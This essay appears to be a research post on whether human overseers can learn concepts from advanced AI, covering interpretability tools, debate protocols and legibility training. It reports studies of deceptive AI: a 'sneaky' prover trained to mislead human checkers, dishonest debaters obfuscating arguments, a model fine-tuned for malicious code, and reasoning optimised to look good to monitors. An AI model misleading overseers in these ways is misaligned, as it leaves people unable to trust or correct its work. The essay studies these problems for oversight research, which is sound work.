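The Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Μαθηματικά και τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), summarizing a Guardian article, gives two examples from the mathematician Geordie Williamson of work that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic did with AI. In July, Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about polynomials. Mathematicians soon understood the counterexample, which showed that they had been approaching the problem in the wrong way. A month later, Alpöge made enormous progress on Hadamard matrices, with no indication of how it had been achieved. A Hadamard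 matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. A computer can therefore check one quickly, but neither the grid nor the check necessarily shows how anyone found it.

The largest test so far came in November, when Alpöge announced an AI-assisted proof of the full Riemann hypothesis. 72news.ru reports that researchers have since verified it. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, or about 250,000 pages, and a person reading 240 pages a day would take almost three years just to read it. Hundreds or perhaps thousands of experts are trying to understand it. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London points out that it builds on structures that human mathematicians created. This should help, because at least the starting points are familiar.

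Bryna Kra, a former president of the American Mathematical Society, says that the ideas are hard to find in the AI proofs she has examined, and that somebody now has to make them clearer. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops for this purpose. In the calculus example, people learned in months what had taken generations to discover. In October's release, the model needed an average of a few hours of computation per result, not counting its training. Experts may need years to understand the whole collection, and much of that effort will go into expressing the ideas clearly.

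### Asking the model to teach

One way to reduce that effort is to have the model explain itself. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that language models actively help people understand them through conversation. The lead author, Been Kim of Google DeepMind, also worked on the study that taught AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters.

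In agentic interpretability, the model tracks what the user knows and finds confusing, and adapts its explanations to fit. The user develops an understanding of how the model works. Kim and colleagues draw on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn best from tasks slightly too hard to do alone but manageable with guidance. They imagine a version of AlphaZero that can talk. It might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with long-term positional play, then design puzzles around a new concept and answer questions about it. The grandmasters, by contrast, had to work out for themselves what their examples had in common.

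Kim and colleagues present this as a direction for research, and their teaching examples are hypothetical. They expect it to be hard to evaluate because the learner's replies shape the explanation. Two people may have very different conversations with the same model, so it's difficult to repeat an experiment or say what caused any improvement. Language models could stand in for learners in early tests, but Kim and colleagues think researchers would still need to measure whether people got better at some task, such as finding faults in a model.

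The more serious limitation is that the method relies on a cooperative model. Kim and colleagues say it may be the wrong tool for high-stakes safety work, where a deceptive model could leave things out or mislead the user. For such cases they prefer "inspective" methods, which examine the model's internals directly. They also suggest combining the two by having a model explain what has changed as researchers alter its internals. A deceptive model would then have to keep its explanations consistent with what the researchers could observe.

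This proposal also lacks one attraction of microscope AI. Byrnes thought that a microscope could be safe because it never predicts how people will react to its outputs. A good tutor has to predict those reactions, and its model of a learner's misconceptions would also help a system exploit them.

### Words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Kim and a colleague argued in a 2025 position paper that people can't understand AI with their existing vocabulary and should develop new words. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues tested a way to do this in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025).

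A language model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a list of numbers called an embedding. Hewitt and colleagues added a new word to a small model, Gemma-3-4B-IT. They put the word into requests such as "Give me a ___ answer" and adjusted only the new word's embedding until the model's answers showed the intended concept. For each of seven simple concepts, including brevity, flattery and wrong answers, they used 2,100 training examples based on 700 questions.

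They measured success by how far each new word closed the gap between the model's normal answers and the training examples. On 100 new questions, the words closed 92 per cent of the gap on average. The word for long answers did worst, at 36 per cent. The method also worked on most of the more complex concepts they tried, such as talk of islands. To test a concept closer to a machine's own, they trained a word for answers to which a stronger model, Gemini, would assign a higher probability. Gemma's answers met this standard 67 per cent of the time when they used the word, compared with 28 per cent when they showed it five examples instead.

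The researchers then asked Gemma what its new words meant. They tested a definition by putting it into the request in place of the new word and checking whether the answers changed in the same way. Longer definitions, which another model compiled from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire, closed 83 per cent of the gap on average. Gemma's first one-word synonym closed only 25 per cent.

Some synonyms, which Hewitt and colleagues call machine-only synonyms, worked on models but would have misled a person. For the word that meant "in a single sentence", Gemma gave the synonym "lack". When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65 per cent of the way to the length of the training examples. The effect on Gemini was even stronger, and its median fell from 37 sentences to 4. A definition can therefore pass the test without telling people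 anything useful.

A long definition can have a related fault. The one for wrong answers closed 127 per cent of the gap, which means the answers it produced were even worse than the training examples. But it called for random words, misspellings and incomplete sentences, so a person who read it might expect gibberish and be unprepared for a fluent but false answer.

Only models learned the words in these experiments. Hewitt and colleagues didn't test whether people who studied a definition could recognize the concept or predict the model's answers. Most of the concepts were also already human ones, so people had little to learn. *Agentic-imodels* (2026), which describes statistical models designed for AI systems to read, has the same gap. It tested interpretability with language models and leaves measuring the benefit to human readers for future user studies.

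### What a model can put into words

A model can teach only what it can express, so it matters how much of its processing it can express. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for the internal representations that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so.

Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, estimates how a small change to the activations at one layer would affect what the model says later. Let h(ℓ, t) be the activations at layer ℓ when the model is processing the word at position t, and h(final, t′) the last layer's activations at the same position or a later one. The researchers calculated

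J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

over many positions in 1,000 passages of text. To read a new activation, they multiply it by J(ℓ) and apply the model's usual last step, which gives a score for every word in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring words describe what the activation tends to make the model say. Averaging is important because an activation may lead to a particular word in one passage for reasons peculiar to that passage. If it makes the word likelier across many passages, the model is probably representing something it could talk about in general.

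When Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply", it only counted, while the lens detected "halfway", "done", "thoughts" and "consciousness". In a model that others had trained to write malicious code, the lens detected "secretly" and "trick". An overseer would want to know about these concepts and could read them without learning anything new.

Only a small part of the model's representations turned out to be verbalizable. When the researchers suppressed these, the model could still speak fluently and understand its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. According to Anthropic's summary, it could also still recall simple facts. Once "France" is active among the verbalizable representations, the model can use it to find the country's capital, currency or continent.

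This is fairly encouraging for oversight, because if elaborate plans depend on representations that the model can put into words, overseers may be able to read them with the vocabulary they already have. It is less encouraging for people who hope to learn a model's skills. In one example, the lens picked up a protein's biological function while Sonnet 4.5 was reading the protein's raw sequence. A biologist would learn the function from this, but not which patterns in the sequence supported that conclusion, and a microscope for biology would need to reveal those patterns. The ELK report raised a similar concern about AlphaFold, that a model might predict well by means nobody could explain.

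Asking a model how it does something may not reveal its real method. Circuit-tracing researchers found that Claude described carrying the one when it had added two numbers by a different method. A model acting as a tutor could likewise give a textbook explanation of something it does another way, without intending to deceive.

Much of what lies outside the verbalizable part may be routine processing, such as keeping track of parts of speech or the number of characters in a line, rather than advanced knowledge. In its basic form, the lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single entry in the model's vocabulary, and Gurnee and colleagues say that many important concepts don't. A concept that no human language has a word for might show up as a strange mixture of words, or not at all.

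New words could fill some of these gaps, but the two methods can't yet be combined. Hewitt and colleagues' model can read its new words but can't produce them, while the J-lens looks for words that a model might produce. If researchers trained a model to use a new word in its own answers, the lens might show when the concept was active. People could then study those cases and try to predict new ones, which would directly test whether they had learnt the concept.

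## Whether learning a machine's concepts stays cheap as models pull ahead

All three proposals rely on people learning from machines, but a rise in the price of learning would not affect them equally. They make different assumptions about finding a concept, putting it into a usable form, teaching it and using it:

| Proposal | Finding | Expressing | Teaching | Using |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microscope AI | Interpretability tools can find the concept in a finished network | Researchers can describe what they find | Decision-makers can learn it in months or years | It helps people who think at human speed |
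| Imitative generalization | Searching for z is nearly as easy as ordinary training | Some readable z fits the data about as well as a network does | People with AI help can follow the parts of z they need | People can label a sample accurately, and a model imitates them on the rest |
| Improving human understanding (ELK) | AI-assisted science, or a search, can reach the concept on a limited budget | The new picture still contains what people care about, such as diamonds | Honest assistants can explain it to the people who label cases | People can label cases that would once have fooled them, and a reporter takes over |

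Microscope AI is the most demanding for learners, because the people who make decisions have to understand the concept and apply it every time. In the other two proposals, a smaller group has to know the concept only long enough to label some cases. But their search for knowledge is more demanding, because it has to keep pace with ordinary training.

### Ways to save effort

Calculus took generations to discover, but students now learn to use it in months. The same is true of much of what universities teach, because teachers drop the false starts and put the rest in a convenient order. A physics student, for example, can learn about gravity without first mastering the epicycles astronomers once used to predict the planets' positions. If overseers can likewise skip most of the steps by which a model reached a concept, they could still learn it quickly even as training becomes far more expensive.

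Good concepts also save effort by covering many facts at once. A chemistry student who understands why lithium, sodium and potassium react alike with water can predict how rubidium will react without having seen it. Networks have a limited number of parameters, so they too benefit from regularities that cover many cases. But a concept that saves effort for a network may not save any for a person. The network that added numbers by combining rotations is an example.

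Overseers can also divide the work. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how debate could do this for a large change to a computer program. One AI system writes the change, and a second claims that a particular function returns the wrong value on a particular input. The first traces the function step by step. The second disputes one step, which calls a software library, and the two then disagree only about which version of the library is in use. A person can look that up without understanding the rest of the program.

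AI tutors might reduce the hours each learner needs. Any estimate of the time they would save on a concept that only a machine has is a guess, because the agentic interpretability proposal offers hypothetical lessons rather than results. Compression, division of labour and tutoring would help with teaching in all three proposals, but they would not make a concept easier to find inside a network.

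### An air conditioner in the thirteenth century

In *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky (2022) claims that an AI system does not build its thoughts from the concepts people use. He thought this was very likely already true of GPT-3, and that little of what it was thinking would translate into human thinking even if people could work out what the network's numbers represented.

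Eliezer Yudkowsky compares a superintelligent system's strategy to an air conditioner shown to people in the thirteenth century. They could study the complete design and still not understand why cold air comes out, because it relies on laws of physics they don't know. He concludes that people could not check all the effects of a "pivotal act" beforehand, his term for an action drastic enough to save the world from other dangerous AI. He argues that any plan for such an act would rely on things the AI had worked out and people had not.

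The air conditioner example shows that seeing a design is different from understanding it. It provides less evidence about how hard the design would be to understand with a teacher. Someone in the thirteenth century could have noticed that a wet cloth cools as it dries. A patient visitor could build on that by showing that liquids take up heat when they evaporate, that compressing the vapour lets it give up the heat as it condenses, and that a pump can keep the cycle going. The learner would need several new ideas in the right order, and could test each one. The example is therefore better evidence that some concepts have many prerequisites than that they can't be taught.

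Yudkowsky's remark about GPT-3 also looks too strong as a description of language models in general, since researchers have found many features in later models that people recognize immediately. But these findings come from small parts of the models' computation, and the models are still far from the superintelligence he had in mind.

Christiano (2022) replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that Yudkowsky's confidence was unjustified. He argued that AI systems might learn much of how to think by predicting people, and might build most of their scientific knowledge through explicit reasoning and experiments that people would recognize as science. He also argued that because these systems are fast and cheap, they could transform the world well before they needed to understand much of it better than people do. He originally added that such systems would make human work on alignment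 obsolete, but withdrew this after a commenter objected.

In Christiano's view, models could become much faster than people long before their concepts moved beyond ours. A system that reasoned like a competent biologist but a thousand times as fast would produce more results than anyone could read, but each would be in familiar terms. Learning the system's concepts would then take little effort. It would also be less necessary, because overseers could ask about most of what mattered in words they already had. In the same post, Christiano also allows for a possibility raised as a worry in the ELK report, that science may be much less efficient than gradient descent, so that AI systems inevitably understand things people don't.

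If Yudkowsky is right, all three proposals fail. People couldn't understand anything that microscopes revealed, no readable z would perform as well as a network, and the best description of the world would contain nothing that corresponds to diamonds. If only some of a model's concepts are alien, microscope AI could still be useful for science, but overseers couldn't judge a plan that depends on the alien ones.

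### The lessons that survived

The comparison with students also has a selection effect, because concepts end up in a syllabus partly because people managed to teach them. Suppose people had come up with 1,000 useful concepts, of which only 50 could be taught in a term. Schools would teach those 50, and the others would survive as the private skill of a few experts or disappear when those experts died. Anyone who looked only at the syllabus would conclude that useful concepts can be learned in a term.

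Gradient descent keeps whatever improves the network's predictions, whether or not people can learn it. Schut and colleagues had to filter for chess concepts they could teach, so the grandmasters saw only a selected sample.

The argument applies less to models that learn from text. Almost everything in a language model's training data was written by people trying to be understood, so the model learns many concepts that people can already explain to each other. A model trained on protein structures or DNA doesn't get concepts this way. The selection effect therefore hurts microscope AI most, because its most attractive uses are in science. It also weakens the case for a readable z in subjects such as protein folding, but leaves it fairly strong for forecasting or law, where people have been writing down their reasons for centuries.

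### When a solution is easier to find than to check

Overseers would have less to learn if they could check a model's work without understanding how it was done. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives several examples of tasks that are much easier to check than to do. A Sudoku can take a long time to solve, but anyone can confirm the solution by looking along the rows and columns. Christiano believes checking work is much easier than producing it in virtually every area of research and development, and he uses this to argue against Yudkowsky's claim that people couldn't check an AI system's most important work.

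In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, alignment researcher John Wentworth disputes the general rule that checking a solution is easier than producing one. He gives the example of programs that halt, meaning that they eventually stop running. Writing one is trivial, but mathematicians have proved that no procedure can determine whether any given program will halt. He thinks people's confidence in checking comes from problems such as Sudoku, which they chose because solutions are easy to check.

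One commenter replied that this compares an easy case of one task with the hardest cases of another. Anyone can make a pile of sand more than six inches tall, but checking that a pile of 6.0000001 inches is over six takes precise instruments. A buyer who can't tell can ask for a taller pile. Likewise, someone who receives a baffling program can send it back and ask for one that obviously halts.

Another commenter mentioned semiprimes, which are products of two primes. They are easy to make, but large ones are hard to recognize. Even 8,633 takes a while by hand, because someone dividing it by each prime in turn doesn't succeed until the 24th, which is 89. If the person who made the number also supplies 89 and 97, one multiplication is enough. Checking can thus become easy when the producer supplies the right evidence.

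Evidence helps an overseer only if it uses concepts the overseer has. For example, seeing a number's two factors doesn't help someone who doesn't know what multiplication is. A further reply to Wentworth makes a related point: people who check someone else's work have to deal with whatever it contains, while people who write their own can stay within the part of the subject they understand.

Wentworth's stronger objection is that a checker has to rule out every security flaw in a program, while an attacker has to hide only one. The first commenter answered that a second AI system could look for flaws, and that people can usually verify a flaw once someone points it out. In the entries he had seen from a contest for writing innocent-looking malicious code, laypeople could recognize the attack fairly quickly after someone explained it. But this does not show that the second system will find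 every flaw, and a third participant pointed out that fixing one reported problem after another never establishes that the program is safe.

*My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (Wentworth, 2024) extends the argument to shopping. Wentworth expects that if he thoroughly researched almost any object in his house, he would find flaws he had never noticed but would have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that buyers don't notice. He expects people who delegate alignment research to AI to have the same problem, because they won't know what to look for. A commenter replied that a buyer with limited time only has to make a good choice, not find every possible improvement, and that his own research into popular products had mostly turned up clever features he hadn't appreciated.

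A buyer who can't judge fridges risks little, because a mediocre fridge does limited damage. Wentworth's concern is more serious for a plan that could do irreversible harm, but it counts more against trusting AI systems without learning from them than against learning from them. A buyer who studied fridges would know what to look for. Among the three proposals, microscope AI is most vulnerable when people try to rule out a dangerous optimizer, because that is a claim about everything in the network. The ELK strategy of AI-assisted science depends on people being able to recognize good explanations from their assistants. Imitative generalization is less vulnerable, since a mistaken z makes worse predictions on D whether or not anyone notices the mistake. But this protection doesn't cover mistakes that D can't reveal. If every husky in D was photographed on snow, for example, a z that treats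 snow as a sign of a husky can still predict well on D.

### Many concepts, or a long chain of them

A model can be ahead of people in breadth, by having many concepts they lack, or in depth, by having concepts they can understand only after learning a series of others. The kind of lead greatly affects how much effort it takes to learn the model's concepts, as an example with invented numbers illustrates.

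Suppose a model has 1,000 separate concepts that people lack, and each takes 40 hours to learn. At 2,000 working hours a year, one person would need 20 years to learn them all, but a team of 20 could divide them and finish in one. Now suppose the model has only 100 new concepts, but each requires understanding the one before. Learning the last one then takes 4,000 hours, or two years. Hiring more people doesn't shorten this, because whoever learns the hundredth concept must first learn the other 99.

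| Change to the example | 1,000 separate concepts, team of 20 | Chain of 100 concepts, team of any size |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 year | 2 years |
| Twice as many people | 6 months | 2 years |
| Tutors halve the hours per concept | 6 months | 1 year |
| Each concept takes twice as long | 2 years | 4 years |
| Ten times as many concepts | 10 years | 20 years |

If there were ten times as many separate concepts, a developer could get back to one year by hiring 200 people. Hiring wouldn't help if a chain of concepts that must be learned in order became ten times as long, so the developer would have to teach each concept faster or find a way to skip some.

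More generally, suppose there are N concepts, the longest chain among them has L links, and each concept takes h hours. A team of T people then needs at least

max(hN/T, hL)

hours. Recruiting people reduces only the first quantity, so beyond a certain size the team gains nothing from growing.

The chain matters even more if developers replace their models often. If a new model arrives every six months, overseers have about 1,000 working hours to catch up with it. At 40 hours per link, a model that adds 10 links to the chain takes them 400 hours, which leaves time to use what they have learnt. At 25 links, keeping up takes all their time. At 40 links they need 1,600 hours, so they fall another 600 hours behind with each model and are 2,400 hours behind after two years, even though no single concept has become harder to learn.

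Breadth can also cause problems, because dividing the concepts among specialists works only if the decision can be divided the same way. A plan for the SmartVault might combine an effect in the transistors, a quirk of the ventilation and a gap in the guards' rota. Three specialists might each approve their own part, because the danger comes from the combination. Someone would have to learn enough of all three subjects to see the danger, or an AI system would have to find the connection and explain it.

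People can sometimes shorten a chain of prerequisite concepts, as physics students do when they skip epicycles, because they need not learn concepts in the order the model acquired them. The length of the chain also depends on what the learner already knows. A concept that a grandmaster can pick up from a few examples would be at the end of a very long chain for someone who had never played chess.

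Depth harms microscope AI most, because the people who make decisions have to learn the whole chain of concepts themselves. In the ELK strategies, a few operators could spend years learning on behalf of everyone else, provided the model they were studying stayed in use that long. Imitative generalization handles breadth well but depth less well. AI assistants can find the relevant passages in an enormous z, but a passage about the hundredth concept means nothing to someone who hasn't learnt the other 99. An annotated network can carry out the intermediate steps for the labeller, but only if the result is something the labeller already understands. Narrow elicitation avoids this problem because it doesn't teach new concepts.

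### An error that neither side can find

AI systems are likely to do much of the teaching, so overseers need some assurance that the lessons are true. Debate is supposed to provide it by having a second system point out any errors. But a dishonest debater can break an easy question into parts so difficult that an honest opponent can't find the mistake, even if both sides know there is one. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, it arose on its own in experiments that Barnes reported in 2020.

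Suppose an argument has 100 steps, all of which must hold for the conclusion to be true. Exactly one is wrong, and neither debater can tell which. If the honest debater challenges a step at random, there is a 99 per cent chance that the step is sound. The judge then sees a successful defence and may accept a false conclusion.

One way to prevent this is to make debaters write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. A 2024 protocol does this, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain, but it requires a lot of work. In the software example, the first AI system would have to document how and why every piece of the program works, so debate would lose most of its intended efficiency.

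Their 2025 protocol changes the debaters' jobs instead. A prover, Alice, breaks the claim into smaller claims. An estimator, Bob, only has to give each smaller claim a probability, not find the mistake. Alice then picks a probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. In the 100-step example, Bob can give every step 99 per cent. Alice can't object, because she doesn't know where the error is either. If the steps are treated as independent, the chance that all of them hold is about 37 per cent, so the judge has no good reason to accept the conclusion.

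Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice without using much more computation than she does. But Bob can defeat some good arguments in the same way. An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable, meaning roughly that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't greatly change the conclusion. An argument with 100 indispensable steps is not stable, because lowering the probability of each step by one percentage point is enough to defeat it. An argument that rests on many overlapping tests of the same program is more likely to be stable. If no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects the claim as a precaution.

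In a revision dated July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that an earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by the definition of stability. Three of them found and corrected the error. The result is still purely theoretical. It assumes that people judge the smallest claims correctly, and it doesn't test whether anyone learns anything from the debate.

Obfuscation is most damaging to the ELK strategies, which need honest assistants to improve people's understanding, and to any version of imitative generalization in which z is too large to read. Prover–estimator debate would partly protect both, but stability may be hardest to achieve where people most need help, since a concept at the end of a long chain may need a long and delicate argument. Researchers who use microscope AI without AI assistants avoid obfuscation but have to do all the work themselves.

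### Being convinced by a wrong answer

A learner can follow an explanation, find it convincing and still judge new cases no better than before. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the few experiments that show how this might happen with AI explanations. The researchers, at OpenAI, had models from the GPT-4 family solve grade-school mathematics problems and write out their reasoning.

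Researchers trained a large model, the prover, to write solutions that would convince a smaller model, the verifier. The prover was rewarded for convincing the verifier with correct solutions when playing a "helpful" role and with wrong ones when playing a "sneaky" role. Between rounds, the researchers retrained the verifier to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. They then asked people to check solutions from different rounds under time pressure.

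As training went on, people became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions and less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's. These people took no part in the training, so the sneaky prover had learnt to mislead them by being trained against a smaller model. GPT-4 also identified fewer wrong steps in the later sneaky solutions, which suggests that the errors were becoming subtler.

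Any adult could solve these problems with a little time, so nobody was missing a concept. An overseer who is learning an alien concept has fewer ways to notice a mistake, because the explanation also supplies the standard for judging it. But the experiment was partly artificial, because the researchers deliberately rewarded deception and the checkers saw one solution at a time, with no opponent to criticize it.

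Earlier studies that Kirchner and colleagues review had mixed results on whether an opponent helps the judge. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that debates between people did not make judges with limited time more accurate. Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that human judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that models trained only to be persuasive could help non-expert judges, both human and artificial. Most of this work used questions about short stories, where a debater can quote the text as evidence. A teacher explaining a new concept may have nothing comparable to quote.

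The obvious safeguard is to test learners on new cases with known answers. Imitative generalization includes such a test, and the grandmasters took a similar one when they solved new puzzles. Testing is harder with the ELK strategies, because they are meant to teach people about tampering that nobody can yet recognize, and the only available answers may come from the same assistants that did the teaching. Microscope AI falls in between. A biologist can test a concept about proteins with an experiment, but nobody can promptly test a concept about how a society will develop over fifty years.

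### Paying for solutions that people can follow

Developers can train models to produce work that is easier to understand, but this may make the models less capable. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a model only for correct answers, it became very accurate, but its solutions became difficult for people to check. Training it to satisfy a verifier as well made its solutions easier to check but its answers less accurate. They call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the accuracy as 60 per cent for the model trained to be legible and 80 per cent for the one trained only to be correct.

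Kim and Lee tried to avoid the tax by separating the two tasks. They first trained one model, the solver, to get as many answers right as possible. They then trained a second, the translator, to rewrite the solver's work in a form that a small verifier could check, while keeping the solver's answer. On a test of 1,024 grade-school problems, the results were as follows:

| Model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
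| Before training | 9.6 |
| Solver trained only for correct answers | 57.0 |
| One model trained to be both correct and checkable | 22.3 |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9 |

The translator gave the same answer as the solver 99.8 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that the tax can be avoided, but the comparison probably exaggerates the benefit. Kim and Lee used small models that were already old, and they suggest that the combined model may have done badly partly because it couldn't reason before writing its solution. They observed that the translations became shorter and more structured, but they didn't test them on people.

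The method shifts some of the work to developers, who have to train a translator and a verifier and run the translator on every solution they want to check. They also need to know the right answers during training, both to teach the verifier and to discourage the translator from making the solver's mistakes look convincing, but nobody has those answers for the problems on which overseers most need help.

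A legible solution also may not contain the concept that the model used. The translator counts as faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, even if it reaches that answer in an entirely different way. Kirchner and colleagues likewise describe legibility as whether people can verify a solution, regardless of how the model arrived at it. Such a solution is no use for microscope AI, which aims to learn what the network knows. It is more useful to the ELK strategies, because an operator can learn from any correct explanation of the tampering, even if the predictor represents the tampering differently.

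In imitative generalization, if the best readable z predicts D less accurately than an unreadable one, the difference in the objective's likelihood term measures how much accuracy is lost by requiring a z that people can follow. Kim and Lee's result offers some hope that a readable version can come close when people already have the concepts, as they do for school arithmetic, but it doesn't show what happens when the translation has to introduce new ones.

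Current training methods may make a model's concepts harder for people to learn. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) is about the written reasoning that many language models produce before they answer.

It points out that developers used to train models almost entirely on text that people had written and ratings that people had given. Developers now also reward models heavily for reaching the right result, which puts less pressure on the models to reason in a way that people can follow. In earlier research, language models had already drifted away from readable English under rewards of this kind.

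Rewarding readable reasoning directly could backfire, because a model might learn to write reasoning that looks good but has less to do with how it reaches its decisions. Yudkowsky similarly objects that training against any detector of bad thoughts favours thoughts that are harder to detect as well as better ones. Separating the solver from the translator keeps this pressure off the solver, but leaves people reading the translator's account. Microscope AI is the least exposed to this problem of the three proposals, as long as developers don't train the network to look good when inspected. Researchers would still have to find and express the network's concepts, which would take more work if models had less and less reason to think in human terms.
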